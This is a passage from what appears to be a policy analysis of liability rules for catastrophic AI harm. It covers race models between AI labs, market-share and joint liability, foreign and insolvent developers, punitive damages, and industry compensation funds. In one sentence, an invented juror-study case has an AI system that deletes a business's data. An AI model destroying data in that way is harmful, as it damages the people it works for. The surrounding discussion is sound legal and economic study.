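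A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has a further reason to go first. If it believes its own AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, going first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 billion to the developer, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy however little AGI was worth. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". The premium grows with D, so a frightening accident could speed up developers that trust themselves more than their rivals.

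### Who has to pay

Liability changes the threshold if it falls on the leader alone. Tan adds a payment that the leader makes when its AGI is unsafe. If the payment is a, the threshold becomes

V = [I + (1 − π)a] / [π(1 − 2S)]

In the example, a payment of $2 trillion would raise the threshold from $111 billion to $333 billion, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. Tan's general rule for a winner-takes-all race is that the leader should pay twice what each player loses. The rule includes only the players' own losses, so accounting for harm to the rest of the world would require a larger payment.

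Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but notes that any smaller payment would still raise the threshold. The leader would post the money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. The equation doesn't quite match this proposal, because in the equation the leader pays only if its AGI is unsafe, which has a 10 percent chance in the example. If an uncertified leader were certain to forfeit its bond, a $200 billion bond would have the same effect as a $2 trillion liability.

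Tan considers only a charge on the leader. Market-share liability would also charge the follower, and Tan's equations are easy to extend to that case. If the leader pays a and the follower pays b after a catastrophe, the threshold is

V = [I + (1 − π)(a − b)] / [π(1 − 2S)]

Only the difference between the two payments matters. The table divides the same $2 trillion in four ways.

| Leader pays | Follower pays | AGI value at which a player deploys |
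|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $0 | $333 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $222 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $111 billion |
| $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $0 |

Splitting damages equally does not delay deployment, because the threshold is the same as with no liability. If the follower pays more than the leader, liability speeds up deployment. That could happen under a scheme like Friedman's if the leader went bankrupt and the follower had to cover most of the damages.

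Unequal fixed shares don't give developers a reason to wait either. Each developer compares what it would pay if it went first with what it would pay if a rival did, and under a fixed share the two amounts are the same. In the three-developer example, A owes $500 billion under a compute rule whether A's model or C's causes the catastrophe. A fixed share rewards caution only when caution lowers the total risk, and in Tan's game waiting doesn't lower it.

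The result depends on how a court calculates the shares. A developer that holds back a dangerous model still uses compute and earns revenue, so it pays whichever of the two the court measures. In the epidemic case, however, a court might count only models that could have supplied the missing laboratory steps. A developer that hadn't released such a model would owe nothing, as even New York's rule excused companies that had never sold DES for use in pregnancy. A developer deciding whether to release such a model first would face almost the same incentive as if only the leader were charged.

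A shared charge can also add to the saviour premium. Suppose each developer must pay $500 billion after a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A developer that believes its own AGI is 90 percent safe and its rival's is 80 percent safe expects to pay $50 billion if it leads and $100 billion if its rival does. The charge therefore adds $50 billion to its incentive to lead.

Even an equal split can make the activity unprofitable. If AGI is worth $250 billion, the leader in the original example expects to gain $25 billion, but it expects to lose $75 billion if each player has to pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe. Investors might then refuse to fund either developer, and the two would have a stronger reason to agree to stop. But a player that was sure its rival was about to deploy would still go first, because following would cost it $200 billion.

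Shared payments also widen the range of risks at which two sides would stop together. In the blog post's game, if each side also had to pay ten times W after any catastrophe, the risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt would fall from 10 to 5 percent. But shared payments can't restrain a developer that expects its rival to keep racing.

### Three labs racing for a prize

Gan drops the assumption that one developer's restraint leaves the risk unchanged. The November 2026 paper models a "takeoff" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. If each uses half, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Slower progress on capabilities leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later model less dangerous.

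Two forces push the labs to go faster than they would if they set their pace jointly. The first is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the business of all three, but a lab that speeds up considers only its own loss. The second is a contest for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

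These forces reinforce each other. One more month of delay lowers a lab's expected value by 0.25 percent because its profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. If the lab counted the danger to all three businesses, it would accept the delay in return for a 2.75 percent reduction in the cumulative hazard. Because it counts only a third of the danger, it requires a reduction three times as large, about 8.3 percent. A rule that slowed all three labs together would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough.

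The table gives Gan's results for two assumptions about how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is.

| What the labs do | Catastrophe probability, high-risk case | Catastrophe probability, lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 75% | 25% |
| Race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| Choose separately, with no contest for the prize | 12% | about 10% |
| Follow a common rule | 6% | 4% |

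In the high-risk case, the common rule cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and lengthens the takeoff to 69 months. Removing the contest has a larger effect in this case than making each lab count all of its hazard. The opposite is true in the lower-risk case.

Gan doesn't model liability, but the second row resembles an ideal risk-based charge. On that reading, the charge would achieve about 60 percent of what a common rule could in the high-risk case and about 80 percent in the lower-risk case. It would leave the contest in place, so each lab would still gain by getting ahead.

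The analogy is loose because Gan counts only the labs' own losses. A charge that also covered the public's losses could be many times larger and slow the labs further. But the catastrophe in Gan's model destroys the labs, so they could pay only with money set aside beforehand.

A fixed-share charge would also slow Gan's labs, in sharp contrast to Tan's result. The racing labs already share the industry's own losses roughly equally, because each loses its business whichever lab causes the catastrophe. If each also had to pay twice the value of its own business after any catastrophe, and could do so, its potential loss would triple. That would offset its counting only a third of the danger, and its incentive to slow down would match the second row of the table. This is the same correction as multiplying damages by the number of firms, and it works because a lab that slows down in Gan's model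 makes a catastrophe less likely.

For the same reason, restraint by one developer does reduce the risk in Gan's model. If one lab in the high-risk case cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. But the restrained lab has a strong incentive to speed up again, so Gan doesn't expect a voluntary pledge to hold.

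The model also explains why Gan expects labs to slow down if they share every capability finding immediately. Each lab's research would advance all three, so no lab could get ahead. Each would therefore weigh the whole danger and choose the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real publication involves delays, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

Safety requirements reduce risk less when they don't limit the speed of development. When Gan raises every lab's spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the racing labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the labs spent the same on safety under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip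 companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. A liability rule that gave credit for safeguards but ignored speed could have the same weakness.

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. A charge that drove one developer out might therefore slow the rest, although a compute-based charge could drive out the safest developer.

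All of Gan's percentages are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose 25 percent as a cautious alternative. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest's importance is partly assumed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest strength produces that level of research in the model.

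### When firms can keep each other to a safe pace

In Gan's model, labs choose a level of research once and stick to it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms face a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm's models exceed what safety research can handle, and a disaster would end both firms' profits forever.

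Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Two cutoffs for the risk of disaster determine what the firms do:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's lowers them by 10 percent, and safety research advances at half speed. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep to the safe pace, so racing is worth an extra 5 percent a year. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is below 5 percent, the firms can't sustain the safe pace, because either would gain by racing.

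Between 5 and 10 percent, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. Both are better off pacing, but neither can get the other to pace by slowing down if the other is determined to race. Above 10 percent, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that always races, because it would give up 10 percent a year in profit growth to avoid a larger risk. Permanent racing by both firms is therefore no longer stable.

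Between the cutoffs, the threat of a renewed race can keep both firms at the safe pace. Each keeps to that pace as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. This works only if each firm learns in time that the other has broken away. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can develop a model in secret until they deploy it. Such secrecy matters most when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With the invented figures above, a constant yearly risk of 5.5 percent and future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than about a year. At a yearly risk of 7.5 percent, pacing can survive about six years of secrecy.

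*Racing to Ruin* examines detection and trust in a related model, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Both firms may race until disaster is certain if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

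In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster hurts the firms only by ending their profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of society's losses, which liability is supposed to make them do. Even splitting liability equally between two firms would encourage pacing, because they would probably have to pay if they both raced but never if they both kept to the safe pace. Charging whichever firm caused the disaster would also encourage pacing.

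Liability could also weaken pacing if it gave developers more reason to hide what their internal models can do. Outside inspectors could shorten how long developers kept those capabilities secret, and developers that contributed to a shared fund might have a reason to watch one another.

### Where the models disagree

In all three models, a developer has some reason to hold back if it pays for the catastrophes it causes. The effects of charging the other developers too differ between the models because they use different assumptions about marginal risk. In Tan's game, a catastrophe is equally likely whichever player deploys, so a developer can't reduce its expected share of the damages by waiting. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the most advanced AI model is dangerous, so a firm that is behind doesn't make anyone safer by slowing down.

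Each assumption fits some catastrophes better than others. If four developers are about to publish models that could help make a virus, it may make little difference if one of them holds back, as in Tan's game. If the main danger is that a lab loses control of its own systems, three labs create more opportunities for disaster than one, as in Gan's model. If the danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had, Fudenberg and Koh's focus on the leader seems to fit better.

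The models also differ on how likely voluntary restraint is to work. Fudenberg and Koh think firms can sometimes restrain each other without a government, while Gan and Tan expect voluntary agreements to fail. They disagree partly because of how they set up the problem. Tan's players make a final decision under the threat of being overtaken, and Gan's can't respond to one another over time. The public statements of 2026 suggest that some developers would prefer to slow down together, as in a stag hunt. But a chief executive risks little by supporting a pause that depends on every rival joining. None of these papers tests its predictions against what developers have done.

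The models also describe catastrophes that ruin every developer, which the epidemic that kills 20,000 people wouldn't do. Without liability, the developer whose model the attackers used might lose some customers, and its rivals might lose nothing. With liability, damages would be most of what a developer stood to lose, so whether one developer or all of them paid would matter more than in a catastrophe that destroyed the industry.

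## Absent, insolvent and foreign developers

A charge can slow a developer only if the developer expects to pay it. In the three-developer example, suppose C is a foreign company that never appears in court, and the court divides a $1 trillion loss in proportion to compute. Someone else then has to bear C's 20 percent share, which is $200 billion.

| Who bears C's share | A pays | B pays | Victims lose |
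|---|---|---|---|
| The victims (several liability) | $500 billion | $300 billion | $200 billion |
| A and B, in proportion to their own shares | $625 billion | $375 billion | $0 |
| A and B, equally | $600 billion | $400 billion | $0 |

In the DES cases, California and New York left missing shares with the victim, while Washington moved them to companies that couldn't prove their own market share. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect everything from A if A had the money. When courts and statutes spread an insolvent party's share among the solvent ones, they nearly always do it in proportion to each one's own share, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In a 1983 California case, for example, two solvent parties with 10 and 40 percent of the fault had to bear 20 and 80 percent of the damages.

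C's missing share is $100 billion if the court measures shares by revenue and $700 billion if it measures them by risk. Spreading the $700 billion among the other developers would raise A's bill from $200 billion to $667 billion. So the measure that best reflects danger also leaves the largest gap when the most dangerous developer is absent.

### Effects on the developers that stay

Spreading C's share gives A somewhat more reason to be careful under the compute rule. If A halves its risk, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year and saves $500 million if the victims bear C's share, or $625 million if A and B do. Spreading has a much stronger effect under a risk-based charge. A would save $2.17 billion, more than twice the harm it prevented, because much of C's unpaid share would move from A to B. C pays nothing under either rule, so neither gives it a reason to change.

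Spreading the share can also drive out a safe competitor. Suppose B's business is worth $3.5 billion a year before liability. B expects to pay $3 billion under several liability, so it stays open. If it also has to cover part of C's share, it expects to pay $3.75 billion and closes, although it causes only $1 billion of expected harm. Some of its customers would go to C. If each developer's risk is proportional to its compute, total risk would rise if C took more than about a tenth of B's business.

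The remaining developers would also have more reason to leave. With C already out of reach, B could save $3.75 billion a year by moving abroad, and A's expected payment would then rise from $6.25 billion to $10 billion. Under several liability, B would save $3 billion and A's payment wouldn't change, so one departure wouldn't encourage another. That is a good argument for several liability, but under that rule victims could collect only half their losses after B left.

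A developer can get much the same result without moving by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets and paying out the profits as they arrive. Making A and B cover the unpaid share would at least give them a reason to object to such arrangements, which is part of the reason Friedman proposes that solvent developers cover for an insolvent one.

### Collecting from a foreign developer

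A company that moves its headquarters abroad can still be sued in the United States if it does business there. Several film studios sued the operators of Hailuo AI, a video generator, for copyright infringement. The operators, a company in Shanghai and an affiliate in Singapore, both used the name MiniMax. As Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains, the defendants weren't subject to general jurisdiction in any state, so the judge looked at their contacts with the country as a whole. An application to register "MINIMAX" as an American trademark was enough for the case to go ahead.

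The studios hired specialists in China and Singapore, who warned that formally delivering the lawsuit there could take eight to 24 months (Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*). The judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the studios filed it.

The widow in the epidemic case would find it harder to establish jurisdiction. Copyright is federal law, which is why the judge could count contacts with the whole country. Her negligence claim rests on state law, so she would normally have to show that the developer had dealings with a particular state and that her claim was connected to them. MiniMax sold subscriptions and paid Instagram users to advertise its product. A developer that only posts free weights on a website has done much less to seek customers in any one state.

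If she won, she would still have to collect the damages. An American court can seize assets in the United States, including money that American customers owe the developer. Moonshot's partnership with Cursor might provide some of that money. For anything more, she would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which no treaty between the two countries requires it to do. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments in ordinary commercial disputes, but they may be less willing to enforce an award that could bankrupt one of the country's leading AI companies.

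Courts also can't recall the model. Moonshot lets developers anywhere download, run and adapt Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). An order to take the weights off one website would leave existing copies in use. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, and more than 300,000 models built from them by others.

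These figures show how large an absent developer's share could be. Google's open models had 418 million downloads over the same period, and Meta's had 227 million. If a court divided a $1 trillion loss among the three companies by downloads, Alibaba would owe 82 percent. If Alibaba didn't pay, the victims would collect only $177 billion under several liability. If Google and Meta had to cover Alibaba's share, Google's bill would rise from $115 billion to $648 billion. A court might have few other measures to use, but downloads are a poor measure of danger because many are of small models that couldn't help anyone make a virus.

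The best Chinese models are also close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on December 3, 2026. The best model with published weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American model with published weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So if every Chinese model disappeared, attackers who rely on published weights would lose about three months of progress and would be using a model whose maker American courts can easily reach.

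Developers also take care for reasons other than liability. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, as Constantin reported, although it had little to fear from lawsuits by American victims. It may have been concerned about its reputation or its own government. One decision is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that a developer beyond the court's reach will take no care.

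### Making the user of the model answer for it

Congress could make deployers, meaning those who use or operate a model, liable for absent developers. Senators Durbin and Hawley proposed this in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). If a developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer and could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the claims against a deployer that had done nothing wrong itself.

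This would reduce C's advantage from being out of reach. An American software company choosing between A's model and C's would know that it might have to pay for C's failures, so it would want a discount or better safeguards from C. The bill would also create a federal claim, which could make the jurisdiction problem easier to solve.

The rule would do little for the widow, because the attackers ran the model themselves and so were its deployer. A business that builds on C's model may also be too small to pay for a catastrophe.

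The bill would also require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States who can accept lawsuits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that a developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, and that the Attorney General could ask a court to stop one that tried. An agent would end the long wait to deliver a lawsuit, but would not give plaintiffs access to the developer's money. A later draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes sections on both subjects.

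### Fault assigned to someone who can't pay

In the epidemic case, the attackers may be a larger missing payer than C. A jury would probably blame them most, and they are likely to have no money. States differ on whether a jury may divide fault between a careless company and a deliberate criminal. Suppose a state allows this and uses several liability, and the jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the attackers. The three developers would then divide only the other 40 percent. With C absent, the victims would collect 32 percent of their losses, compared with 80 percent if the jury assigned no fault to the attackers.

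Jurors may also blame the AI model, which can't own anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 experiment with 199 Americans whom they recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.
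2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned a pair of liability rules and divided the fault once more, with a calculator showing who would pay what.

In the first stage, 69 of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case, for a total of 97 judgments. In 71 of those judgments (73 percent), the deploying company did not take over all of the AI's share in the second stage, and some of it went to the victim, the user or both.

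Part of that shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent). The higher figure is right only if the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee.

One participant's answers show what this can cost. In the manuscript case, the participant first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user is insolvent. Under several liability, the victim collects $30,000 from the company, but would have collected $55,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's original share. Under joint and several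 liability, the company would owe $75,000 even on the second split, because only the victim's own fault would reduce the award.

Under joint and several liability, victims still can't recover the share of damages that jurors shift to them. In 23 of the 97 judgments, jurors shifted part of the AI's share to the victim but none to the user. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend the rule, partly because learning about it in the third stage raised the proportion of judgments that put any fault on the company by only an estimated 0.6 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly be zero.

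The participants worked alone and online, judging small accidents without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. The percentages might be quite different in a trial over thousands of deaths. The experiment does show that some people blame a party that can never pay, and that the deploying company often doesn't cover that party's share.

### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

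Developers within the court's reach may also be unable to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. The developer has less than $1 trillion in assets, say $800 billion. Under strict liability it would lose everything in either disaster, so its expected loss is $8 billion for both releases and it chooses the more profitable one.

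Under negligence, choosing the safer release can affect whether the developer pays at all. If that release made a jury 20 percentage points more likely to clear the developer, it would save $1.6 billion in expected losses. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when the possible damage would bankrupt the developer. A company's lawyers could also tell its executives that better testing might save the company, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

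In a second example, Ramakrishnan gives the developer $5 billion in assets and a choice of three safety programs to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. The table shows what each program would cost the developer, including expected liability, assuming that a court applying negligence always clears a developer that meets the required standard.

| Safety program | Price | Risk left | Cost under strict liability | Cost if negligence requires the advanced program | Cost if negligence requires the comprehensive program |
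|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society because it prevents $800 million more expected harm than the advanced program and costs $150 million more. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. If a court requires the advanced program, the developer adopts it, as Ramakrishnan would expect. But if the court requires the comprehensive program, the developer returns to the basic one, because risking its $5 billion is cheaper than complying. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if the court requires less than ideal care.

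With $40 billion in assets, the same developer would choose the comprehensive program under strict liability, but under negligence it would stop at the advanced program if the court required no more. So the choice between the rules depends on the developer's assets and how much care the courts require.

Weil favors strict liability because courts may apply negligence too leniently. The standard example is a truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the store. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but almost no judge would let a jury call it negligent if the driver was careful. Weil expects courts to similarly excuse a dangerous release if no known precaution could have prevented the failure. Ramakrishnan replies that the driver's detour is acceptable under social norms but the developer's release is not, and quotes the British judge Lord Reid, who said that if cricket can't be played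 on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all."

Strict liability also doesn't require a court to know which precautions would have worked. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil says that neither governments nor the leading developers yet know how to make AI systems safe. He therefore wants the developers, which have most of the expertise, to bear the cost if they don't find out how.

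Dividing the damages would restore some of the incentive that insolvency removes. If the developer with $800 billion in assets owed only a 10 percent share, it would pay $100 billion after the smaller disaster and $500 billion after the larger one. It could afford either amount, so the safer release would save it $4 billion in expected payments. That saving is only a tenth of the expected harm prevented, but under strict liability for the whole loss, the safer release would save the developer nothing.

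### Punitive damages for disasters that didn't happen

Some losses are too large for any developer or insurer to pay. As Weil understands it, current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at very roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 of the 20,000 deaths in the opening example's epidemic.

Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network and does modest damage, but could have done much more. The court would award the company ordinary compensation. A jury would then estimate the risk of unpayable harm that the developer took by deploying the agent, and add part of that expected harm to the award. The addition would be larger if the precautions needed to prevent the break-in would also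 have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

In an example Weil gave in the AXRP interview, a system has a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. If the developer could expect 100 related smaller cases, punitive damages in each would have to be about $810 million.

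American law doesn't currently allow this. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. The Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely be more than nine times as large, so $5 million in ordinary damages would usually support at most about $45 million in punitive damages.

Weil would start with a low estimate of what developers can insure and let them prove they can insure more. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would face punitive damages only for the risk of losses above that amount. Market-share liability would be hard to combine with this scheme because Wisconsin's rule, for example, bars punitive damages when the plaintiff can't identify the company responsible.

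Trout objects that no court has used punitive damages this way, that the awards might violate due process, and that the change would affect all of tort law. Trout also doubts that there will be enough smaller accidents closely related to the disasters. An engineered virus, for example, might cause no small outbreaks before a large one. Even where related cases exist, Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely. Trout adds that developers might learn little from the awards about what to fix, and might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety work.

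Weil argues that juries' estimates don't have to be accurate in each case, because a developer deciding whether to take a risk will respond to the average award it expects. Errors therefore matter less if they aren't consistently too high or too low. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about variation, but it doesn't address the effect of a strong legal team, which would push awards consistently downward.

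Trout's alternative, the government insurance program, would charge developers a fee for each large training run. The developer would pay while it still has money, and no victim would have to win a lawsuit first. Trout concedes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either, so for the worst risks the fee could only serve as a deterrent. The fee would also be hard to collect from a developer that trains its models in another country and gives the weights away.

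## Compensation funds paid for by an industry

A compensation fund collects money from the companies in an industry and pays the people they harm. It can replace lawsuits or cover what lawsuits leave unpaid. With a fund, the widow in the epidemic case might not have to show which developer's model the attackers used, and the developers could pay in while they were still solvent. Whether a fund would also make developers more careful depends largely on how it sets their contributions.

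### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives US nuclear plants two layers of coverage for harm to the public. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), an owner owes at most $158 million per reactor, or about $166 million with a surcharge. With 95 reactors contributing, the two layers can pay up to $16.3 billion per accident. If damages exceeded that, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

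In exchange for this cap, operators give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Critics call the cap a subsidy, while supporters say it guarantees victims money they might not get, or not as quickly, through ordinary lawsuits. Damage from a very large accident could exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

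The largest set of claims so far came from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No accident has reached the second layer, which would take more than six years to collect in full because an owner never has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

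The price of the private insurance partly depends on risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the insurance, inspects plants and adds surcharges based on its engineers' ratings. The second layer works like a fixed-share charge and does not vary with risk. After a $10 billion accident, the insurance would cover $500 million and each of the 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident, would owe $100 million. An operator with one reactor would therefore pay about 1 percent of the damage it does to the public, although it would also lose an expensive plant.

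The amount a plant owes also depends on what counts as one reactor. A plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as a single reactor and owe at most $166 million, rather than the $996 million it could owe if each were counted separately. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer. A charge per AI model would raise the same difficulty, since developers decide what counts as one model.

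### Vaccines, oil spills and bank failures

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several vaccine makers out of the American market. Injured people must file a claim with the program before they can sue a maker. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the evidence points to another cause. The program has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

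The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. Until 1997 the tax roughly followed the danger of each type of vaccine. A dose of the old diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine was taxed $4.56, and a dose of polio vaccine 29 cents. But every maker of the same vaccine paid the same rate, so a company that made its version safer did not lower its tax. The FDA is mainly responsible for keeping vaccines safe.

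The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for tanker spills in their member countries. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The funds then cover further losses up to a cap, using a levy on each tonne of oil from companies that receive large amounts by sea. The funds have paid more than £700 million for about 150 spills. Tanker spills have fallen by more than 90 percent since the 1970s, but governments also required double hulls and tightened inspections during that period, and the levy gives importers no reason to choose safer ships because the rate is the same whichever ship carries the oil.

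The United States has its own oil spill fund, which has relied mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Trout expects funds of this kind to produce the worst moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the cost. Trout considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, charges banks according to their risk. All banks paid the same rate until 1993, and many economists think flat-rate insurance encouraged failing savings institutions to gamble in the 1980s. Rates now depend on examiners' ratings and financial measures. Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, large banks pay between 2.5 and 42 cents a year for every $100 by which their assets exceed their capital.

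The FDIC can also charge surviving banks after a failure. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in 2023, it protected even the deposits above the insured limit. That November, it estimated the cost of doing so at $16.3 billion. It recovered the money through a charge on other banks that resembles the one on nuclear operators, except that each bank paid in proportion to its own uninsured deposits.

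| Fund | How it sets contributions | Do they follow the payer's risk? | What it has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Private insurance, then an equal charge per large reactor | Partly for the insurance; no for the charge | About $71 million for Three Mile Island |
| US vaccine program | 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented | No | More than $5 billion |
| International oil spill funds | Levy per tonne of oil received by sea | No | More than £700 million |
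| US deposit insurance | Rates based on examiners' ratings and financial measures | Yes | About $16 billion for uninsured deposits at two banks |

The effect of the FDIC's pricing is hard to separate from the effect of its supervision, because examiners can also order a bank to change its practices. Underground fuel tanks offer a cleaner test. Trout cites research by the economists Yin, Kunreuther and White on an American state that closed its fund for cleaning up leaks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance priced according to risk. Costly leaks fell by more than 20 percent. This is good evidence that how a fund sets its prices affects safety, at least for a familiar technology with thousands of accidents to learn from.

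### Companies that cover for failed rivals

Friedman's shared residual liability comes from a different kind of fund, the state insurance guaranty fund. When an insurer fails, the fund pays its policyholders' claims and charges the surviving insurers, generally by market share, measured by the premiums they collect in the state.

The evidence on these funds is discouraging. Mayers, Lee and Smith found in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* that insurers' investments became riskier after states created the funds. The increase was significant only for insurers owned by investors, not for mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. In *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, Bohn and Hall found that property and casualty insurers sold unusually large amounts of new insurance in the years before they went bankrupt. Their explanation is that customers pay premiums long before they make claims,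 so selling policies is a way to borrow from them. A guaranty fund lets even a very risky company borrow this way cheaply. The competitors who would have to pay evidently didn't stop it. Financially strong insurers have sold less insurance, or left, in states where they might have to pay for weak ones.

Insurance guaranty funds are an imperfect comparison because they protect customers who might otherwise avoid a financially weak insurer. Most victims of an epidemic never chose the developer, so a fund wouldn't make them less watchful. The lesson about competitors applies more directly, because insurers already share costs in the way that Friedman expects would lead developers to police one another.

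### Friedman's scheme

Suppose C causes a $100 billion catastrophe and can pay only $40 billion. If the shares followed the risk estimates in the three-developer example, A would have to pay $40 billion of the remaining $60 billion and B would have to pay $20 billion. To limit moral hazard, Friedman proposes an "exhaustion threshold", under which A and B would pay nothing until C had run out of money. C would lose everything it had with or without the scheme, so its incentive to be careful would stay the same.

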